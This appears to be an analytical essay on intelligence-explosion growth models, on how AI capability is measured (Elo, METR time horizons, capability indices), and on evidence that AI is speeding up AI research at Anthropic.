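With a gain of 3, the loop amplifies itself only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well short of AGI, and $\mathcal{R}$ never rises above about 1.06. The system still crosses the AGI threshold 11 years earlier than it would have without feedback, because it keeps the capability it gained while the loop was amplifying itself. When it crosses, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.74 and falling. This loop therefore needs neither unbounded growth nor continuing acceleration to produce general intelligence.

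With a gain of 15, AGI and superintelligence arrive less than six months apart, and then the system levels off below the same ceiling as all the other systems. An intelligence explosion in the everyday sense can therefore happen even if growth is bounded.

The years deserve little weight because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys in which the experts' median date was around 2050, and picked the gains to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, since nobody has measured them directly. An advance that raised the ceiling could start another period of acceleration, so progress might come in several bursts.

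Regardless of those numbers, an advantage can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ per cycle, so extra chips and staff can speed up the loop's amplification only up to a point. A cycle is the time an improvement takes to return as better research, and Burtsev's reference value is half a year. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.5$ and two cycles a year, an advantage can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year.

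### Growth in generations

The equations so far assume that improvement is continuous, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up the next. Real AI development comes in steps, because someone has to train a new model, or at least rewrite and test a piece of software, before an improvement can help. Ord shows that improving in steps changes the conditions for singular growth.

Let $\Delta A_n$ be the gain from the $n$th time round the loop and $T_n$ the generation time, which is how long that round takes. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

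$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

In words, the generation times must have a finite total and the gains an infinite one. The proof is short. Each round adds only a finite amount, so an infinite level requires infinitely many rounds. Those rounds can all happen before some date only if their durations have a finite sum. And infinitely many rounds still won't take $A$ past every level if the gains add up to something finite. The possible outcomes are:

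| | Gains have a finite total | Gains have an infinite total |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation times have a finite total** | reaches its ceiling by a finite date | singular |
| **Generation times have an infinite total** | approaches its ceiling forever | unbounded, but finite at every date |

A toy model that Ord takes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff satisfies both conditions. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

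Making generations shorter matters far more than making gains larger. Ord compares a loop whose generation times shrink as $1/n$ with one whose times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$. The first can multiply $A$ by $2^A$ in every generation and still not be singular, because its generation times (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) have no finite total. The second is singular even if its gains shrink as $1/n$. With a first generation of one year, it would reach infinity after about 101 years. But by the time its total gain reached 100, a generation would last far less time than light takes to cross a proton.

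Singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, is impossible if generations have a minimum length. If each takes at least a day, a year contains at most 365 generations, and 365 finite gains have a finite sum. Ord expects there to be a minimum. Among the loops that might improve AI, a cycle takes seconds for an agent that rewrites the software around it, months for pretraining, and decades for a new way of making chips. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would probably run out unless the slow loops also continued.

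A minimum time per generation prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't guarantee slow growth. Suppose a system starts at level 2 and each generation adds $A^2$, where $A$ is the current level. The next five levels are 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. At two generations a year, the system reaches the last of these in two and a half years.

In Ord's own picture of an intelligence explosion, human research first produces exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generations, so the percentage growth rate rises. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally it flattens out below a ceiling. AGI could arrive in any of these phases, including the first.

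### What measurements can settle

Jafari and colleagues propose, roughly, measuring $r$ today to try to forecast future growth. They would estimate the percentage increase in the speed of improvement for each 1% increase in capability. In the growth equation that slope is $r$, so a value above 1 would be a warning of singular growth.

The power law may not hold outside the measured range. Suppose the true relationship is $dA/dt = A \log A$, which Ord thinks is plausible if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their findings. Growth would then be doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but always finite. Someone who measured the slope at $A = 100$ would get about 1.22, and extrapolating from that with the power law would wrongly predict that $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date. The true slope stays above 1 but falls towards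 it as $A$ grows, and is 1.07 at a million.

Rising growth rates aren't a reliable sign of singular growth either. If a measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly $e^{0.05t^2}$, which grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every point in time. A loop that slows down over the observed range may also speed up later. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve out to infinity, which no finite set of measurements can cover. Ord concludes that a slope above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 some evidence against, but that neither is decisive.

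Reaching AGI is easier to forecast than unbounded growth because only improvement below the AGI threshold matters. The time to reach AGI is the integral of $dA/f(A)$ from today's level to the threshold, where $f(A)$ is the speed of improvement at level $A$. Forecasters still have to extrapolate, since nobody has observed the stretch just below the threshold, but only as far as the threshold.

### "Flatline or blow up"

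In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky described recursion as a change from $y = f(t)$, where progress depends only on time, to $dy/dt = f(y)$, where it depends on what the process has already achieved. He argued from history that natural selection, a roughly constant force, improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and that human brains, also roughly constant, then improved technology exponentially or faster. An AI that redesigned its own mind would feed the last step of this chain back into the first, so he expected the loop to flatline or blow up. Anything in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

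In the same essay, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations. The essay *Why AI may not foom* objects that it isn't clear which equations the chain is supposed to contain. Still, the claim is specific enough to compare with the models.

The narrow gap between flatlining and blowing up can be read as $r = 1$. In continuous time, growth becomes infinite in finite time for any $r$ above 1 and eventually falls behind any exponential for any $r$ below 1. But growth can fall behind an exponential without flatlining. At $r = 0.5$, growth is quadratic and a hundredfold improvement takes 18 units of time. The boundary is also much less sharp over a limited range of improvement than in the limit. A hundredfold improvement takes 5.8 units of time at $r = 0.9$ and 3.7 at $r = 1.1$, while a millionfold improvement takes 30 and 7.5. Since AGI is at a finite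 distance, the modest differences may be the relevant ones.

Yudkowsky gave another reading in the comments on *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a companion essay. There he claimed only that a self-improving AI won't happen to move at a human pace. One commenter objected that the constant in the equation can take any value, so no particular value separates fast from slow. That is true, but it partly supports Yudkowsky, because if the pace could be anything from nanoseconds to billions of years, people would find only a small part of that range manageable.

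Another commenter objects, more convincingly, that people will build the AI and at first supply its parts, which ties the loop to human timescales from the beginning. Current loops include training runs that take weeks or months and people who check the results. They start inside the middle range that Yudkowsky thought they would miss, and they can leave it only by shortening their generations or greatly increasing the gain from each. That range therefore looks considerably wider than he allowed, at least early in the process.

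Yudkowsky and Hanson also debated how much a collection of models can show. Hanson imagined a start-up whose founders study many models of demand and find that almost all predict either failure or billions in profit. He said investors should still expect failure, because very few companies make billions. Yudkowsky answered that some companies do, so no universal law of diminishing returns rules it out. Both points seem right, since the equations show that explosive growth is possible in principle but not how likely it is.

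The historical evidence may be more useful for judging whether self-improvement hits a ceiling than for predicting an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky noted that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and took this to mean that evolution didn't run into diminishing returns on better brain designs before reaching the human level. Hanson thought the difference in brain size was far from enough to show this. Even if evolution hit no ceiling below general intelligence, it was searching among brains, and the designs open to today's AI developers may have different limits.

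A ceiling also undermines Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement either blows up or flatlines. Burtsev's strongest loop blows up and then flatlines, passing both AGI and superintelligence before it levels off.

### Chollet's case for linear progress

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of science. He argued that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Science, for example, produces better tools for doing science, but it runs into bottlenecks, communication overhead and ever longer training for new researchers. He wrote that in practice such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement" (sigmoidal means S-shaped, like the logistic curve).

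In the blog post *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that they can achieve with 100 units of effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet inferred from this that the impact of a given amount of effort falls exponentially.

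Chollet then imagined an AI that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before. The total gain is therefore finite, and the rate of progress falls towards zero. The AI can keep progress linear only if its resources grow exponentially, at a rate that matches the decline. He added that progress could look exponential at the start if there were enough big discoveries to make.

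This loop fails both conditions of Ord's theorem. Its gains have a finite total, and its generation times never approach zero because its bounded knowledge can speed it up only by a bounded amount. But the ceiling was built into the simulation. A hundred discoveries worth 50 points each on average contain about 5,000 points, so no researcher, however clever, could take the field beyond that. Chollet acknowledged that progress would be proportional to effort if there were infinitely many discoveries, and he tried to account for new fields and paradigms by assuming that they also come from a finite pool. The simulation shows why easy discoveries come first, but it can't show that discoveries about intelligence run out, let alone that they run out below the human level.

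Chollet's claim of linear progress is easier to compare with Jones's model. Both start from the observation that exponentially growing resources have produced only steady progress. Jones takes steady progress to be a constant percentage increase each year, while Chollet takes it to be a constant amount of added understanding. Both can describe the same history if Chollet's measure is the logarithm of Jones's, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate rises in a straight line.

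Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He "broadly" agreed that recent science has progressed linearly, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hamper a single AI. Against the general claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, he cited the growth of the world economy. That is a good counterexample to the claim, but it is weaker against the 2012 model, because the economy has grown with the help of more people and capital, while Chollet's stagnating AI has fixed resources.

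Their disagreement about speed is partly a matter of degree. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, and they had computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster. So he too expected bottlenecks to reduce the gain substantially. He objected to treating the mere existence of a limit as a reason for calm, and compared this to reasoning that a supernova is harmless because it isn't infinitely hot.

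Chollet's forecast of linear or sigmoidal growth doesn't rule out AGI. Linear growth has no ceiling, and sigmoidal growth could still reach AGI if its ceiling is high enough. In his 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that civilisation "may eventually lead to artificial brains with greater intelligence" than a single human's, but he denied that one such brain could then quickly build a better one by itself.

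## Does the answer change with the way intelligence is measured?

The choice of measure can change whether intelligence seems to grow steadily, explosively or towards a ceiling. But if two scales rank every system in the same order, a system that passes a threshold on one also passes the corresponding threshold on the other, so the argument that bounded growth can reach general intelligence holds on both. A more serious problem is that many popular measures cover only some of the abilities that general intelligence requires, so a system could improve on them forever without becoming generally intelligent.

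### One system on several scales

Thorstad's evidence against an intelligence explosion included the linear improvement of chess programs. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that claims of linear progress in chess depend on the use of Elo ratings. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Ignoring draws, player $a$ beats player $b$ with probability

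$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_b - E_a)/400}}$$

so each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, its Elo rating rises in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct.

The growth exponent $r$ depends on the scale in the same way. At $r = 0.5$, $A$ grows quadratically, so its growth speeds up, while the square root of $A$ grows at a constant rate and the growth of its logarithm slows down. Whether returns diminish also depends on the unit of improvement. An estimate of $r$ from today's systems, like the one Jafari and colleagues propose, therefore partly reflects the choice of scale.

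Even the existence of a ceiling can depend on the scale. Suppose an AI agent completes each step of a long task correctly 99% of the time, and this figure rises by a tenth of a percentage point every month. The average number of steps between failures is 1 divided by the failure rate:

| Month | Reliability per step | Average steps between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 200 |
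| 9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows the growth equation with $r = 2$, so it has a mathematical singularity in month 10, even though the agent merely stops making mistakes that month. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is essential, meaning that no change of coordinates removes it.

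Conversely, any measure $A$ that grows without limit can be given a ceiling of 1 by reporting $A/(A+1)$ instead.

### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale does not affect whether or when a system crosses a threshold, as long as the new scale keeps systems in the same order and the threshold is converted too. For example, a system that reaches 100 on $A$ reaches about 4.6 on the natural logarithm of $A$ at the same moment. A loop that levels off above the threshold on one of these scales also levels off above it on the other.

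Singular growth stays singular under some changes of scale. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. $A$ and its logarithm are similar. In the earlier example with $r = 1.5$, $A$ is 10,000 at time 1.98 and its logarithm is only 9.2, but both become infinite at time 2. Reliability and steps between failures aren't similar, because reliability can't pass 100%.

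Super-exponential growth is less robust, since it can disappear even when one measure is replaced by a similar one. If $A$ grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. METR finds or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has a model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

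$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\alpha$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time. With $\alpha = 1$ and a horizon of 27 hours, a model would complete 90% of three-hour tasks and 10% of 243-hour tasks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the longest horizon for public models was 27 hours, measured on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

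It is much less clear whether this is exponential growth in intelligence. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on about 50 benchmarks into one number, rather like an IQ. The index has risen in a nearly straight line while the horizon has curved sharply upwards, but Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different axes. On METR's older tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

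Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from the human side of the comparison, because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. Treating hours as units of intelligence also has the odd result that the update from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, which had one of 719, would count as a bigger advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Hours are still a sensible unit for some questions, such as when AI will be able to do a month-long research project.

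Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

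The level of the horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. In its January version, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in about four months, so an error of that size would hardly affect a forecast of when it will pass a given level. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

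In the formula, the chance of success approaches 100% for tasks of every length as $h$ grows, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's set. Ord therefore compares the horizon to the time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity, or the ability to keep learning from experience or to learn from few examples, because the tasks don't test for these. Another system might also solve much harder computing problems with less computing power. A very long horizon is therefore not enough for general intelligence, though a generally intelligent system would probably have one.

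### When measures disagree about the order

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Loss and overall test scores sometimes rank models in opposite orders, which a change of scale can't cause, so they depend on different sets of abilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5.

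Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. METR sees no matching change in the Epoch index or in its own capability index, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, which can raise test scores even if loss hardly changes.

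### Two abilities that soar and two that stall

Suppose general intelligence requires four abilities, with human level at 100 on each, and a system starts at 40 on all of them. Every generation doubles its programming and maths scores. Memory gains 16 points in the first generation and judgement gains 8, and each later gain is half the one before:

| | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
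|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 40,960 |
| Maths | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 40,960 |
| Memory | 40 | 56 | 64 | 68 | 72 |
| Judgement | 40 | 48 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| **Mean** | 40 | 66 | 109 | 190.5 | 20,512 |
| **Minimum** | 40 | 48 | 52 | 54 | 56 |

The mean passes the human level of 100 in the second generation and then grows without limit, while the minimum, judgement, never passes 56. Someone who tracked only the mean would report an intelligence explosion in a system whose judgement was still far below the human level.

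The mean also depends on the scale. With a geometric mean, which averages logarithms, the second generation scores only 96 and the system doesn't cross the threshold until the third. The minimum avoids this problem, because changing how the numbers are spaced doesn't change whether all four abilities have reached human level.

Hendrycks's ten-area definition caps the score for each area. With a cap of 100 on each ability, the mean in the example would level off at 82. Such a cap may be too strict, since a system that kept good notes might manage with a memory worse than a person's. People define general intelligence differently partly because they disagree about how far one ability can substitute for another.

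Ord makes the same point about computing power. He argues that even unlimited effective compute might not let current architectures and training methods succeed at tasks that have no clean procedure for rating answers. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Without such checks, performance may plateau, so a singularity in efficiency could still leave a system below human level at some tasks.

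### Tasks with and without checkable answers

The November update from Kinniment and colleagues also covered tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgement is improving, whereas in the table it stays fixed. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That bar is presumably a lower standard than being useful to METR's staff.

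Time horizons are also shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which suggests that ability at real work is improving more slowly than benchmark performance. If the ratios were constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by only about a year and a half, given a doubling time of 3.6 months.

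### Can gains in one ability carry over to others?

One objection to the table is that abilities aren't independent. A system that gets much better at maths may also get better at judging arguments, and even weak transfer could be enough if it continued. If every generation's gains in programming and maths also added 2 points to judgement, judgement would reach 100 after about 22 generations instead of stalling at 56. If the transferred gains halved each generation, they would add only 4 points in total, and judgement would stall at 60.

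The main evidence for transfer is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why a single index can summarise their scores. Lewis compares this to people's scores on different mental tests, which also rise together. However, developers usually improve many things at once, including model size and the range of training data, so scores could rise together even if training on maths did nothing for judgement.

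Other evidence suggests that transfer is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with models that reason before answering improving two to three times faster than those that don't. Those three measures were concentrated in maths and programming, where programs can easily check answers. The fourth, based on an unusual set of machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. We would expect this difference if the gains were partly specific to the tasks that developers train on, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure, so a change would be hard to detect.

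Abilities also improve at very different rates within the same models. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Without it, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 reach 50% reliability only on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer with this reliability has doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

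None of these comparisons isolates transfer. A more direct test would be to train one model further on maths alone and measure how much its judgement improved.

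## Is AI speeding up AI research, and are returns diminishing?

AI is very probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A month earlier, Google had reported no significant speed-up. Optimists and sceptics agree that advances are getting harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI labour will grow fast enough to compensate. This matters a great deal for forecasts of an intelligence explosion but much less for whether AI reaches human level, because even the leading sceptics expect rapid progress.

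### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself.

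The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and estimates both from the scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If $a$ is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and ten more points of capability raise this to 73%. But a model that is already 30 points above the difficulty scores 95%, and another ten points raise this only to 98%. So on a nearly solved benchmark, a small difference in score represents a large difference in capability, and how large depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This is a real problem here, because Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of its benchmarks.

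METR compared the rise in the index since October 2025 with its rise before then:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure is lower when all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less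 tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

If Anthropic made unusually slow progress before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued earlier that the jump might also be temporary, because Claude Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new tier of larger models. Its high score might reflect an unusual amount of training compute, and progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and the scores of newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

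METR is much less certain how much of this acceleration comes from AI, and guesses that the share is perhaps 80%. If the contributions add, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and everything else accounts for 0.2. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic named hiring as probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Acceleration can also happen without a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration to a change in training method, which in 2024 produced models that reason before they answer.

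Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the details could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The redacted evidence might strengthen or weaken the case, though METR saw it before reaching its conclusion. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate in public, and in an August document it had said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. From figures in the private version of that document, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

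If METR is right, human-level AI should arrive sooner. A level on the index that was six years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.9 times that pace. Across METR's range, it would be between two and five and a half years away. This applies only to abilities the benchmarks measure, and the benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks.

The finding is much weaker evidence for explosive growth, because METR measured only one change of pace. It would have found the same thing if AI had doubled the speed of research once and then sped it up no further. The loop also still depends on people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

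### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by a factor of about ten. The estimate assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and it depends on three further assumptions.

Cotra first assumes that researchers affect only part of progress. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. If software supplied a share $s$ of the earlier growth and training compute is still growing as before, then doubling the total requires software to improve

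$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

times as fast. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between two-thirds and a half.

The next assumption is that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to software progress. In the usual economic model (called Cobb-Douglas), the pace of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up:

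| Software's share of earlier growth | Speed-up of software needed | Speed-up of labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1/2 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.45 | 3.2 | 10.3 |

The last row uses Genewein and colleagues' estimated growth rates for hardware, investment and algorithms. Because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for software, which implies 4 to 9 for labour.

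Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find, so faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Suppose that at the old pace, labour and experiment compute both had to double every year to keep software improving steadily. At 2.5 times that pace, the combined input has to double 2.5 times a year. Hiring and new chips still supply one of those doublings, so AI has to supply the other 1.5. Because the combined input grows only with the square root of labour, AI has to double labour three times a year, an eightfold rise. A labour speed-up that began at 6.3 times would need to reach about 10 times after three months and 50 times after a year to keep progress at its new pace. The yearly doubling is my own assumption and the least certain number here, but any version of this calculation implies that a one-off boost from AI fades.

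A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes. Having ten times as many researchers would not be equivalent, because they would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same quantity by a company's preferences. The speed-up is fourfold if the company would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI but four hours of work from each technical employee for every hour that passes.

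There is little direct evidence for a tenfold speed-up. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up by a factor of about 12 on average, but they voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to the eightfold figure and got a speed-up of more than 2 times from each, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3.

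These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey is older than the Slack polls and Anthropic's staff use internal models that outsiders don't have. Still, the main evidence for a tenfold speed-up is the calculation. Anyone who finds that speed-up implausible could also use the calculation in reverse, as a reason to think that AI has less than doubled the pace of progress or that something else has contributed more than METR believes.

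Cotra's essay also concludes, more dramatically, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Such explosive growth requires each round of progress to raise research labour by more than enough to offset the harder problems that follow. A tenfold speed-up today doesn't establish this. Someone could accept the argument for the tenfold speed-up but expect the speed-up to stop growing and progress to slow down.

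### Are chips the bottleneck?

The extra progress may owe a lot to extra chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have four times as many ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to give them four times the compute. Software progress then becomes four times as fast. Labour contributes a factor of $4^{0.55}$, or 2.1, and compute a factor of $4^{0.45}$, or 1.9.

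This accounting attributes 55% of the effect to labour and 45% to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applies that split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to compute and 20% to everything else. This doesn't contradict METR's confident statement about compute, which concerns the compute used for training models, not for experiments. The argument also fits interviews in the METR assessment, including one in which a researcher described being limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

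Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's accounts. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic can always get more compute at the same price. This is probably false, because the company has to buy chips or take them from training and customers. If the price rises steeply, Anthropic adds less compute and AI gets more of the credit. For AI to get the full 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

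Part of this disagreement is about what to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them worth buying, neither increase would have happened without AI. But the distinction matters for Cotra's estimate. For software to progress 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise 6.3-fold if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only about threefold if it is double that trend.

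It matters even more for whether the loop can accelerate. An AI can write code for its successor within hours, but it can't manufacture chips that way. As before, returns to research are doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research input. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimated is 1.58 doublings. The research input is harder to measure, so here are two possibilities:

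| Yearly growth of labour and experiment compute | Returns if both keep growing together | Returns if experiment compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 4-fold | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Once AI does all the research, the loop accelerates if the relevant number in the table is above 1. The last column multiplies the returns by 0.55 because it covers the case where only labour can increase. In the first row, the loop accelerates if experiment compute keeps up with AI labour and slows down if it doesn't. Uncertainty about past inputs matters just as much, because it alone is enough to put the values in the middle column above or below 1.

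One reply to the compute objection is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If the number of experiments fully kept pace with AI labour, the middle column would apply even without new chips. That seems plausible for small experiments, but less so for methods that researchers can test only at the scale of the largest models, because that scale keeps growing.

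The Cobb-Douglas model may overstate how much extra labour speeds up progress, because it lets labour substitute for compute without limit. With Greenblatt's exponents, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 45 times as fast even with no new chips. In practice, having a thousand times as many ideas might only lengthen the queue to test them on the same chips.

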